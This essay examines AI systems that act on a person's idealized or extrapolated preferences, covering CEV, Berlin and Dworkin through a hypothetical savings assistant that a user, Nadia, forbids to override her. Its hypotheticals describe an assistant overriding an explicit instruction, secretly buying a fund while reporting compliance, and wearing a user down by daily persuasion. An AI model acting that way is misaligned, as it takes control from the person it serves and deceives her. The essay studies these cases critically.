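# When people refuse to be idealized: AI systems that model what a person would want on reflection

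## What idealizing a person's preferences means, and what can be refused

An AI system that acts for someone needs an account of what that person wants. The simplest is what the person says they want. But people misspeak, and they make choices on bad information that they later regret, so some designers aim for what the person would want with more information, more time to think or fewer biases. Philosophers call this an idealized or extrapolated preference. The most ambitious version is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed as the goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would act on the extrapolated wishes that humanity shares. Commercial assistants already use milder versions.

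Some users will understand that a system is trying to serve a wiser version of them and still tell it to stop. That instruction is a refusal of idealization. It creates a problem for the designer, who idealized users' preferences because their instructions are sometimes a poor guide to what they want.

### Stated, revealed and idealized preferences

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI might align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. A coarser division is enough for the problem of refusal.

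A stated preference is what a person says they want, either now or in a record they made earlier. Stated preferences have gaps. Someone who asks for a flight to Lisbon on Friday has not said which airline, so an assistant that books the flight has to choose one. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that frontier models systematically fail to tell when a user's stated preferences settle an action and when they leave it open. An agent may therefore do things the user never authorized and present them as the user's preference. But filling a gap in what someone said is different from overriding what they said, and only overriding raises the problem of refusal.

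A revealed preference is what a person's choices suggest they want. Economists have long relied on revealed preferences, and some AI researchers want systems to learn from them too. Gabriel lists difficulties with this approach. Many goals can fit the same behaviour. Rare situations, such as emergencies, provide little behaviour to learn from. People also choose things that harm them because they lack information, have an addiction, or have learned from a life of deprivation to expect little.

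Retirement saving shows how much people's choices can differ from what they want. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) report figures from four American companies that changed how employees joined the pension plan. Six months after starting work, between 25% and 43% of employees had joined when they had to sign up themselves, compared with between 86% and 96% when the company enrolled them unless they declined. Employees' preferences probably didn't change that much with the enrollment procedure.

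Inferring preferences from choices is even harder when the preferences change over time. In an example from Beshears and colleagues, an investment lowers wellbeing by 4 units and raises it by 6 one period later, and the investor gives everything beyond the present moment half weight. Beforehand, the loss and the gain both lie in the future, so the investment is worth −½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 1, and the investor plans to make it. When the day comes, the loss counts in full, the total is −4 + ½ × 6 = −1, and the investor backs out. These choices reveal two incompatible preferences, and an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell which one to serve.

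This is much of the case for idealizing, and it is a good one, but most of it counts against inferring preferences from behaviour and less clearly against trusting what people say they want. At one company, two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little. Of those, a third planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did. What these employees said was probably a better guide to their preferences than what they did, and Beshears and colleagues themselves argue that economists should give some weight to people's reports of their own preferences.

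An idealized preference is what a person would want under improved conditions, and writers disagree about how much improvement to allow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences quotes the philosopher Richard Arneson's version, which is what a person would prefer after thorough deliberation, with full pertinent information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) distinguishes informed preferences from ideal ones. Informed preferences are those a person is able to form on accurate information and with considered judgement. Ideal preferences are those the person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, which no one has ever had.

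On either grade, someone has to choose the conditions, and that choice is not neutral. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) treats calm, full information and time to ponder as things people can have preferences about, since some people feel that their true wants come out in heated moments. There may also be no finished preference for a system to find. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), people construct their preferences out of values, norms and reasons, so a preference is useful evidence about those things but a poor target in its own right.

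AI assistants already in use combine these kinds. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, asks Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires, deeper goals, autonomy and long-term wellbeing. It counts a user's reliance on Claude as acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection, which is an idealized standard. It also warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way.

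### Fred's box and Nadia's savings

Yudkowsky introduces extrapolation with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and still hands over box A has followed Fred's decision but left him without the diamond. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along.

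The helper could advise Fred to ask for box B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond into box A. The first two do not override Fred. Once he has seen inside the boxes, he will ask for B himself, and his request will match his volition.

Other gaps are wider, and Yudkowsky grades them by what he calls distance. An extrapolated wish is at short distance if the person would readily agree with it once it was explained. It is at medium distance if the person would need long education and argument before finding it obvious in retrospect. It is at long distance if the person's present self finds it completely incomprehensible.

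Suppose Nadia has an AI financial assistant that can move her savings, and she tells it to keep them in cash. The assistant tells her it predicts that after a month of study she would choose an index fund, which holds the shares that make up a stock market index. Nadia replies that it must go by what she says now, not by what she would say after study.

The assistant's prediction is plausible. Choukhmane and de Silva (2024), in *What Drives Investors' Portfolio Choices?*, studied American workers whose employers had changed the default retirement fund for new staff. Of those who started in a fund without shares, 42% moved towards shares within a year, while only 5% of those who started in a fund with shares actively got out of them altogether. With some further assumptions, the economists estimate that 94% of these savers would prefer to hold some shares if switching took no money or effort.

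However, that figure describes savers in general, and the idealization behind it removes hassle rather than adding knowledge. It also comes from observing which savers bother to make an active choice. Nadia made one when she chose cash, so by the same reasoning she looks more like one of the 5%.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, partly tested whether study changes people's minds about financial risk. They had 596 Cornell students make hypothetical retirement investments and then reconsider them. Among the 237 who came back for another session, students shown pairs of their own choices that conflicted revised them 46% of the time, against 1.9% for pairs that already agreed. The revisions mostly made their choices more consistent. The economists found no evidence that reconsidering systematically changed how much risk the students would accept on average,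 but their estimates are noisy, and reviewing one's choices in a session may not have the same effect as spending a month learning about investing.

Suppose the assistant is right about Nadia anyway. If it were probably wrong, she could simply say so, and nobody would need a theory of refusal.

Unlike Fred, who lacks a fact and would change his request on learning it, Nadia has heard the prediction and stands by her request. She still lacks what the month's study would teach her, but she knows that and knows which way it would probably sway her. The index fund is at medium distance from Nadia, while box B is at short distance from Fred.

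Yudkowsky also describes a more stubborn Fred, who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and is then indignant to find box A empty. He calls this Fred's volition "muddled". Nadia is not muddled in that way, because she has said in her reply what to do if the prediction is right. Yudkowsky thinks that between human beings, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He does not extend this rule to very powerful machines. He thinks a genie that explained why a wish was dangerous and then granted it anyway would not be helping.

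Nadia has capacity, meaning that she understands and reasons well enough, by legal and clinical standards, for her own decision to stand. She knows what cash and an index fund are and can follow the assistant's argument, but she does not accept that it should determine what happens to her money.

She has given two instructions, one about her savings and one about how the assistant should treat her instructions. The second is the refusal of idealization, and a person could give it even while agreeing with the assistant about index funds.

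### What Nadia might be refusing

When someone like Nadia says no, she could be refusing any of several things. If an assistant misunderstands which one she means, it will either stop doing things she welcomes or keep doing the thing she minds.

Nadia might object to the assistant modelling her at all. To predict what she would choose, it has to study her spending, messages and past decisions, and she may find that intrusive however good the predictions are. Yudkowsky allows for the possibility that people would not want "a mere machine without an immortal soul" to predict them. Nadia could hold this objection and still accept idealization. For example, she could forbid the assistant to keep any profile of her, then ask her sister, who knows her well and works in a bank, to do whatever a better-informed Nadia would want, even if Nadia protests. In practice, the assistant can't idealize Nadia's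 preferences without a model of her, so her ban would prevent that too, as a side effect.

Or Nadia might accept the profile but object to the better-informed self built from it. She is happy for the assistant to learn that her rent goes out on the third and that she overspends in December. She may even let it hold any transfer she orders after midnight, because she has cancelled nearly all of them the next morning. In that case the assistant is predicting what the actual Nadia will say, whereas she objects to it constructing what a better-informed Nadia would say. She may reasonably reject the conditions that define the better-informed self, or regard that self as a stranger. Fumagalli, who defends informed preferences, quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's complaint that a self with radically different capacities is "a different individual altogether".

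A more practical reason is that whoever builds the idealized self may put their own opinions into it. In *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), language models voted on policy questions for 100 invented Americans. As a "delegate", the model predicted how the person would vote. As a "trustee", it estimated how each outcome would serve the person over time and voted accordingly, which is similar to idealization but not quite the same. On contested questions, trustee votes that gave most weight to the long term moved towards the model's default votes, the ones it cast when it had no voter to represent. For GPT-4o, agreement with the default rose from 63% to 83%. Averaged across the models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

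The trustee votes also moved towards expert opinion on questions that experts regard as settled, such as cutting carbon emissions. But the models' defaults already matched the experts on every one of those questions, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the models were reasoning better as trustees or just reverting to their defaults. The voters were also invented, so nobody could ask them. Even so, a person who tells such a system "that isn't me, that's you" might well be right.

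Finally, Nadia might accept both the profile and the idealized version of herself, and object only to the assistant acting on the result against her word. In her reply, she asked for no more than this. She could still find the prediction interesting and want a new one every January. Beshears and colleagues describe a familiar human equivalent, in which a doctor gives expert advice and the patient is free to ignore it. This objection rules out less than the others, but it is the one that forces a choice, because the assistant must either leave the money in cash or move it.

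An assistant could get around Nadia's refusal without ever acting against her word, by bringing up the index fund every morning until she gave in. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises this problem for any system that aims only to satisfy the preferences people express. That standard doesn't distinguish a system that respects a person's agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what the person comes to want.

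### Three positions

There are three broad positions on what the assistant owes someone in a case like Nadia's. The first is that the assistant should idealize the refusal as well, and give it weight only if Nadia would still make it after the kind of reflection she is refusing. The second is that her actual refusal is decisive, so the assistant must go by what she says even if a better-informed Nadia would say something else. The third is that how much her refusal counts depends on what it protects, which might be her final say over her own money or her ability to live by her deeply held commitments.

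## The view that the refusal should itself be idealized

People sometimes refuse things for bad reasons. Suppose Nadia told her assistant to do what she says because she had read a false story that the assistant earns a commission on index funds. If she would drop her refusal on learning the truth, it seems odd for the assistant to hold her to it. The reason for idealizing her request for cash was that it might rest on a mistake, and so might her refusal. On the first of the three positions, a consistent designer treats both instructions alike.

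One argument for idealizing is that without it, people could never be wrong. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a short essay against moral relativism, argues against the idea that whatever a person disapproves of is wrong for that person, because then nobody could be mistaken about right and wrong, and reflection would be pointless. The same objection applies to the view that a refusal is wise just because someone made it. It has much less force against a rule that the assistant must obey even an unwise refusal, since Nadia can be wrong about her savings, and know that she might be, and still be the person who decides.

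The most developed version of the position is in the essay where Yudkowsky proposed CEV. He was designing for a very powerful AI that would serve all of humanity, which raises the separate problem of how one person could refuse when the AI extrapolates everyone's wishes together. But his method can also be applied to one person and her savings.

### How CEV extrapolates a wish

Yudkowsky defines CEV with a list of clauses, and the first four change the person. In the first, people know more, as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond. In the second, they think faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, see and prefer a much simpler way. In the third, they are more the people they wished they were. In the fourth, they have "grown up farther together", because nobody develops their views in isolation.

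The third of those changes is the most ambitious. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve and explains that Steve hurts other people. The AI looks inside Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that will grow stronger over the years. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

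Under further clauses, when the AI cannot predict which way people would go, it should leave their options open and wait for them to decide. When people's wishes conflict, it should consider how strong the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong and clear wish held by 10% of humanity might block a weak and confused one held by 60%.

The last two clauses apply the method to itself. One lets the process rewrite or replace itself if people would want that. The other, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", matters most for refusal. Before working out Fred's volition, the AI checks whether he wants a given desire included in it. This check could exclude Fred's hatred of Steve, and it could also exclude a refusal. Suppose Nadia refuses mainly because the assistant's advice reminds her of a former husband who controlled her money, and she would be embarrassed to find that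 this was influencing her pension decisions. Her refusal would then carry less weight by her own standard. If instead she wants her wish to run her own affairs to count heavily, the AI has to give it that weight.

This is an attractive way to treat a refusal. The refusal enters near the start of the process, and the AI judges it by Nadia's own views about which of her motives should be considered. But it is hard to say which version of Nadia should decide this. If her present self decides, she can say that her refusal should outweigh everything else, and that settles the question. Yudkowsky's wording is ambiguous, but he says that a volition should include only what a person "would want" it to include, and that the result should be consistent under reflection. That suggests a partly idealized Nadia decides whether the actual Nadia's refusal counts.

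Yudkowsky also offers three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, distance, muddle and spread, which he admits are ad hoc. Distance is greater for Nadia's index fund than for Fred's box. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain if they didn't get a banana but wouldn't want it if they did. Spread is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute. Nadia's refusal has little muddle, but its spread is harder to judge because it depends on how many different ways her reflection might go.

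### Whose "no" carries further

Yudkowsky wants the AI to be conservative about saying "yes" and to "listen carefully for 'no.'" As distance, muddle and spread increase, reasons for doing something should weaken much faster than reasons for stopping something. He imagines an 80% chance that humanity's distant future selves will attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

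The "no" in the cheesecake example comes from the future selves and stops present people from doing what they want, so the rule favours Nadia less than it seems to. If she wanted to put all her savings into a friend's restaurant, the rule would let her better-informed self block the plan on fairly uncertain evidence. To buy an index fund on her behalf, the assistant would need a much more reliable extrapolation. This gives her some protection, but only because the assistant's proposal is uncertain, and she would have had the same protection if she had said nothing.

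Yudkowsky is also unsure that the rule belongs in CEV. Later in the same essay, he decides that his rules about degrees of influence fit better in a description of a pleasant future society than in the AI's starting instructions. He worries that if every large change needs wide agreement, people will be stuck with whatever the programmers wrote first. He says the rules might still go in the starting instructions if they don't cause that problem.

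### The exit and who can use it

Under CEV, if people's extrapolated selves don't want anyone to act on their extrapolated wishes, the AI replaces itself with something they want more, or shuts down in an orderly way. Yudkowsky considers it a strength that this follows from doing what extrapolated people want, so he did not have to add it as a special rule. If people's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or shut down, rather than guess.

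On this view, the assistant would predict how Nadia would answer two questions after a month of study. What should happen to the savings? And should the assistant act on that answer even though the present Nadia has told it not to? Her predicted answers could be "index fund" to the first and "no" to the second. A better-informed Nadia might remember how much it meant to her to manage her own money and tell the assistant to leave the cash alone.

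That makes four possible cases. In all of them, what Nadia actually says about her savings is that they should stay in cash.

| Nadia now | Nadia after extrapolation | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts idealization | Accepts idealization | Buys the index fund |
| Accepts idealization | Refuses idealization | Leaves the money in cash |
| Refuses idealization | Accepts idealization | Buys the index fund |
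| Refuses idealization | Refuses idealization | Leaves the money in cash |

The extrapolated Nadia decides all four cases. If the present Nadia changes her mind while her extrapolated self stays the same, the assistant's action doesn't change. Even in the last case, where she refuses and gets her way, the assistant leaves the money alone because her extrapolated self agrees with her.

Nadia's actual refusal gives her some influence over the result, but not control, because it is only part of what the assistant extrapolates from. Yudkowsky says that a person's immediate decision "does count for something", though the predicted horror of a future self may outweigh it. If Nadia refuses firmly and repeatedly, a good model of her will include whatever makes her do that, so it will be more likely to predict that she would also refuse after a month of study.

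Yudkowsky does leave room for an actual refusal. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", a living person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject all of it, with no power to alter it. He also thinks the programmers may switch the AI off before they set it irrevocably in motion, but must not tinker with its results: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Only the programmers and their appointee could stop the process without being idealized first, and everyone else would have to rely on them.

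A later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes a more elaborate set of checks in which only extrapolated people vote. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth, then extrapolates the project's contributors and has these extrapolated contributors vote the result up or down. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out any decision-making that would ignore other people's welfare if it had the power. If they reject the second result too, the AI shuts down safely.

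The procedure also includes an odd step in which the AI deletes any worry an extrapolated person has about being checked, and extrapolates the person without it. This is meant to keep the prospect of a check from changing the answers being checked, which makes sense as a precaution against strategic behaviour. But it also lets designers remove a particular objection before anyone has counted it. Someone who refused idealization because they didn't want this kind of supervision might find that their extrapolated self no longer minded it.

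### Whether genies may do what friends may not

Yudkowsky's rule is that, between human beings, Fred's continued disagreement settles the matter. He argues that people are too unreliable at extrapolating one another's wishes and have evolved too strong a tendency to interfere in others' lives "for their own good". He would not believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred himself protested. He accepts a few exceptions, such as parents and children. But he thinks that "humans ain't genies", and that a very powerful machine therefore calls for different precautions.

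Both of his reasons for deferring to Fred concern faults in the helper. Anyone who thinks these are the only reasons should accept that a machine could override Fred if it extrapolated reliably and had no tendency to meddle. But a better machine would not change the mind of someone who thinks Fred should have the last word because it is his life.

Nadia's assistant is not such a machine. When researchers asked language models to vote in people's long-term interests, the models' votes on contested questions moved towards their own default opinions. That looks like unreliable extrapolation, and perhaps meddling. A company that earns more when its customers buy funds would add another source of bias. So by Yudkowsky's reasoning, an assistant like this should follow the rule for humans. Arbital recommends CEV only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI to a very complicated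 target, and warns against using it for a first attempt. Neither account supports a company in overriding its customers' refusals now.

Even if the assistant did become that reliable, Yudkowsky's example of the genie that grants Fred's dangerous wish would not settle Nadia's case. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between killing someone by granting such a wish and shooting them, which is a good reason for a powerful machine to refuse some requests. But Nadia is asking the assistant not to act. To apply the example to her savings, we would also have to think that failing to rescue people from their mistakes is about as bad as helping them harm themselves. Yudkowsky does think of CEV partly as emergency first aid for humanity, but a person might reasonably want to be rescued from extinction and not from earning low interest on their savings.

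Yudkowsky was also asked what happens if someone disagrees with a CEV once it is running. He thinks it is silly to argue with your own extrapolated volition, and dangerous because you would be building a case against a conclusion you would otherwise have reached. But he also says that a CEV has no moral authority and that he would be under no obligation to move his opinions towards it. He wants to make his own decisions "so that someday I can grow up and vote". He expects direct voting to take over once people are wise enough that their decisions match what they would want on reflection.

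This leaves dissenters free to think what they like, with some prospect of a real say later. Until then, Nadia could disagree with her assistant, but that wouldn't stop it from moving her money. One questioner told Yudkowsky that he was uncomfortable with a CEV coercing individuals. Yudkowsky replied that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a starting process that allows coercion. He had once held a strict version of libertarianism but was no longer sure of it.

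### Reflection may give no single answer

All of this assumes that there is a fact about what a better-informed Nadia would say. There may not be one.

Suppose the assistant simulates Nadia's month of study twice, using the same books and articles in a different order. In the first simulation, she begins with the history of investment returns and sees how much inflation has cost people who held cash. Then she reads accounts by people whose relatives took over their finances. She finds these accounts sad, but by now she thinks of control over her money mainly as something that has been making her poorer, so she would let the assistant act for her. In the second simulation, she reads the accounts first, and they convince her that she never wants to be in that position. When she gets to the figures on returns, she treats the difference as the price of staying in charge, so she would refuse.

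Both procedures are reasonable, and at the end of the month both Nadias know the same things. They differ in how much they care about control compared with money, and no further fact about the stock market would settle which of them is right. Even if the assistant ran the simulation a thousand times and 700 of the Nadias accepted idealization, the majority wouldn't be right in the way that accurate thermometers are right about the temperature, because there is no independent fact about her wishes for the simulations to measure.

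Some evidence suggests that preferences depend on this sort of thing. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research showing that people answer survey questions differently when the order changes, and that they like a medical treatment more when it is described by its survival rate than by its death rate, even though the probabilities are the same. These are mostly quick judgements, and a month of thought might remove the effects. The Cornell students who reconsidered their retirement choices did generally become more consistent. But people can become consistent in more than one direction, as with the two simulated Nadias, who each have a fully consistent set of views.

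A defender of idealizing can reply that most reasonable procedures will give the same answer on many questions. No version of Nadia wants to lose her savings to a fraudster, whatever she reads first. If the assistant blocked a payment to a fraudster despite her general refusal, it could fairly say that she would want this on almost any account of "would want". Arbital's similar answer for humanity as a whole is that the AI should act where people's extrapolated wishes agree, for example in not wanting a hostile machine to destroy them, and should not interfere where they differ, for example on pizza toppings.

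Arbital considers a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could ask which they would pick from all three at once, or work out which they would enjoy most. It could let them choose their own topping and only make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. Or it could predict what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If that prediction varies wildly with how someone explains the problem to them, the helper should use one of the other approaches.

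For Nadia, this suggests that the assistant can let her own choice stand when different ways of reflecting give opposite results. That would be a sensible rule, and it would make the first position much gentler in practice than the four cases suggest. However, the assistant will only detect the disagreement if it tries more than one procedure. If it simulates a single month, it will get a definite answer and no sign that another month would have reversed it.

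The next problem is who chooses the procedure. The assistant could idealize Nadia in the way she would want, but if this means what an idealized Nadia would want, the assistant must already have picked a way of idealizing her. Checking whether the idealized Nadia approves of the process that produced her doesn't help, because she very likely will. Whether she read first about returns or about lost control, she will think that was a sensible place to start. Her approval wouldn't even rule out brainwashing, since a Nadia brainwashed into favoring index funds would probably approve of that too.

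Yudkowsky recognizes this problem and has a partial solution. He says extrapolation has to start from the "foothills" of the current self. The AI first makes relatively plain improvements, such as more facts and faster thinking, and asks the improved person what wisdom is. It then makes the person wiser by that definition and asks again, tracking how far the person has moved from their current self. This avoids the circle because the present person sets the initial direction.

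That may be good enough for someone who is happy to take the first step, but Nadia has refused. Her present self told the assistant not to start, and it can't appeal to her extrapolated self until it has started, so neither can justify starting. The assistant could look for support in her other attitudes. She checks reviews before buying things and is glad when friends correct her, so she evidently values being well informed. But then the assistant is using her general habits to overrule what she said about this exact question, and the designer, not Nadia, decided that the habits take priority.

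The first position also gives Nadia a strangely passive role. If her refusal is right only when an idealized Nadia would agree with it, then her task in deciding is to guess what that other Nadia would say. Suppose she does the month of study, and any further study she likes, and then asks what to do. Telling her to do whatever a fully informed Nadia would do doesn't help, because she is now the fully informed Nadia and still has to decide.

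If some version of Nadia has to make a decision that no further version of her can check, it is not obvious why a hypothetical Nadia may make it and the actual one may not. The assistant's prediction is a fact about her, like the fact that she would start smoking again if she moved back in with her old flatmates. She can take it into account or decide that it doesn't matter. Her refusal might even be part of how she becomes a person who looks after her own money. This doesn't show that she will decide well, and someone can accept all of it and still prefer decisions that people make when they know more of the facts, but it does mean that the assistant's prediction is no substitute for her own decision.

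Yudkowsky has a related worry that if people always consult their extrapolated volitions, they may one day get the answer that consulting them is the only method they know. He thinks people should therefore invent their own philosophies, and he concludes that a CEV should help quietly, without arguing with people or even showing them its reasoning. That might keep people from depending on its opinions, but a quiet assistant would never have told Nadia about the index fund, so she would have had no prediction to reject.

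### Why improve a preference at all?

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) raised a more basic challenge. Many philosophers think that things are good for people because people want them, but add that only informed or otherwise improved wants count. Enoch asks what justifies the addition. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to put a fresh battery in their watch, because the time is independent of the watch and a working watch tracks it better. But if the watch made it three o'clock by pointing to three, whatever it showed would be correct, and there would be no reason of this kind to repair it.

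The same dilemma arises for preferences. If Nadia's wants determine what is good for her, it is unclear what improving them would correct. If there is something to correct, what is good for her seems to depend on more than her wants.

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) sets out the replies that Enoch considered. Theories that idealize give more believable results than theories that count every actual desire, but Enoch thinks a theory needs a better rationale than getting the right answers. People do try to learn more about an option before they trust their desire for it, but he thinks they do so because they believe there is something to find out. He concedes that philosophers who openly aim to revise the ordinary idea of value are in a stronger position.

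Sobel thinks Enoch missed the best reply, which is that information gives people an accurate view of what they are choosing. He compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have the person cleanse their palate between flavours and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil the same one every time. They don't need to know which flavour will win or think that one of them ought to. They want the person to react to how each ice cream really tastes. Similarly, Sobel argues, a desire that rests on a false picture of something is not fully a desire for that thing.

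He also says people don't have to feel alienated from their informed desires. For example, visitors who ask locals where to eat don't feel that the preferences they form as a result belong to someone else.

This is a convincing answer in the ice cream case, and it justifies some idealizing of refusals too, but less than the first position needs. Nadia has refused to let the assistant act on its predictions against her word. To see that arrangement accurately, she would need to know how often the predictions are wrong, how easily she could reverse a transfer, and what it would be like to open her account and find that the money had moved. She would not need a month of stock market history, which is mostly about the index fund. The assistant can tell her most of what she needs to know. If she then refuses again, there is little left for Sobel's kind of idealization to correct.

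Sobel is also writing about what is good for a person, not about who gets to decide. Even if the index fund is better for Nadia by his standard, she might still have the right to turn it down. He also recognizes that an accurate view of every option may be impossible. In earlier work, he pointed out that nobody can compare all their possible first kisses, because after a few, the rest would no longer feel like first kisses. Life with an assistant that overrules its owner may be similar. After ten years of it, Nadia would know much more about what it was like, but she might no longer be able to judge it as someone used to running her own affairs. Enoch replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, which again criticizes theories that base value on people's responses but favor some responses over others.

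### Two alternatives from 2026

Some recent proposals still hold that AI should serve something better than people's immediate reactions, but do not rely on CEV's kind of extrapolation. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should live up to people's aspirations. People say they want accurate and honest AI, but they tend to reward agreement when they rate its answers, so training on those ratings produces flattery. Kazeev and Phan would instead train AI to a fixed floor. It would pursue competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, but only within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above the floor, it would adapt to people's different values.

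They describe the floor as what people want on reflection, but they base it on the argument that almost any set of goals needs accurate information and predictable rules, not on a prediction of anyone's reflection. They also refuse to let "even extrapolated wanting" override the floor. For example, patients who have too much confidence in a treatment are more likely to keep taking it. A CEV system would lie to patients for this reason if it predicted that idealized people would approve, but a system with the floor would not lie to them, whatever it predicted.

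This would give Nadia some protection. Her assistant could not secretly buy the fund and report that the money was still in cash, or exaggerate the safety of shares to change her mind. The honesty rule would not stop it from overriding her openly. But Kazeev and Phan want AI to adapt to the user on legitimate trade-offs between values, and control against returns is probably one of these, so they would presumably let her keep her cash. Communities could publicly challenge the floor itself, but a user could not opt out of it, even one who really did prefer flattery to accuracy. Kazeev and Phan therefore avoid the problem of extrapolating each person by setting one standard for everyone.

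*Constructive Alignment* starts from the idea that people form their preferences partly through interaction, including with whoever is asking. On this view, even a well-designed month of study is another influence on what Nadia wants.

One of its proposed safeguards, reflective endorsement, uses the person's actual future self where CEV uses a hypothetical one. It requires a system to act so that the person would not reject the results, judged by the preferences they have at the end. Formally, if τ is the whole course of events and θ_T is the person's preferences at the final time T, the dissatisfaction D(τ; θ_T) must stay below some tolerance ε. In principle, this is easier to test than an extrapolation, because somebody can ask Nadia in a year whether she is happy with what happened.

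But the assistant would have a year to influence her preferences. If it talked about index funds every morning until she came to love them, she would endorse the result, and the change would pass the safeguard. *Constructive Alignment* therefore also limits influence. It measures the gap between the person's expected preferences under the system and what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. It then caps both the gap at any one time and the total of the gaps over the period.

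For example, suppose we score Nadia's willingness to let the assistant decide from 0 to 1, and that her score would stay at 0.1 if the assistant didn't raise the subject. Instead, the assistant tries to persuade her every day, and her score rises to 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 over four weeks. The weekly gaps from 0.1 are therefore 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If the total allowance is 0.5, the assistant breaks the limit in the third week, when the running total reaches 0.6. The assistant's behaviour would be unacceptable even if Nadia is content to hand over her savings by the fourth week.

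This is a sketch, and *Constructive Alignment* leaves whoever builds the system to choose the baseline, the allowance and the way of measuring preferences. These are the most difficult choices, and each involves a judgement about what kinds of influence are acceptable. A human tutor might be a fair baseline for an educational system, but a baseline for a financial assistant is harder to choose. Under the framework, though, the less certain a system is about what someone wants, the more it should favour keeping that person's options open. If Nadia's answer depends on which book she reads first, the assistant should be very uncertain and leave the decision with her.

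## The view that an actual refusal is decisive

On the second position, the assistant must leave Nadia's savings in cash because they are hers and she has said no. This holds even if it knows exactly what she would choose after a month of study. If the assistant left the decision with her only because it was unsure what she would want, she would lose that protection as soon as it became sure.

### Berlin and the "real" self

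The classic warning against overriding people in the name of their wiser selves comes from the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin 1969), he distinguished two senses of freedom. People are free in the negative sense to the extent that others don't interfere with them, and in the positive sense when they are their own masters. Berlin thought the positive sense was easier to abuse because it suggests that one part of a person should rule and another should obey, which lets someone else claim to speak for the part that should rule.

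Berlin accepts that it is sometimes justifiable to force people towards a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. At most, this implies that they would not resist if they were as wise as the person forcing them. But that person may go on to claim that they already want the goal, because their "real" selves want it, whatever they say. Nobody then has to take their protests seriously, since they are supposedly getting what they chose. Berlin calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat what someone would choose if he were different as what he actually chooses.

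Suppose the assistant buys the index fund and then tells Nadia that it has carried out her wishes. If it had admitted overruling her, she could at least have asked what right it had to do so. Yudkowsky's word "volition" makes it easy to describe the purchase as her wish. Fred would hardly mind such a description, since he will agree once he looks in the boxes, but Nadia still refuses after hearing the prediction.

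Berlin adds that the same trick works with negative freedom. A company could promise never to interfere with its users but mean only their idealized selves.

Berlin objects mainly to a false description, however, and his objection would not apply to an assistant that openly overruled Nadia for her own good. He says that this kind of coercion may occasionally benefit the person coerced. He gives a good reason to be honest about overriding people, and a historical reason to fear those who do it, but anyone who thinks Nadia should have the last word needs a further argument.

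### Why a prediction of consent is not consent

Ronald Dworkin criticized the political philosopher John Rawls in a 1973 article, *The Original Position*. Rawls had argued for two principles of justice by imagining people who choose them without knowing their own talents, tastes or ambitions. Dworkin objected that nobody ever made this agreement. If people actually sign a contract, he argued, their signatures are a reason to hold them to it, even if one of them has miscalculated and the terms are bad for him. A hypothetical contract provides no such reason, because it is "no contract at all".

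In one of Dworkin's examples, two people are playing poker and discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other is about to win and refuses. "You would have agreed to this if we had discussed it before we started," says the first player. That may be true, but Dworkin thinks the real argument is that abandoning the hand is fair, and the imaginary agreement adds nothing to it. If the second player could show that it wasn't fair, he wouldn't also have to answer the claim that he would have agreed.

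The same is true of Nadia. If a month of study would lead her to buy the index fund, it is presumably because she would learn about inflation and long-run returns, which the assistant can tell her about now. Its prediction, like a knowledgeable friend's opinion, may also be evidence that the reasons for buying are better than they look to her. But she can reject a friend's opinion, and the fact that she would change her mind after studying doesn't commit her to anything now.

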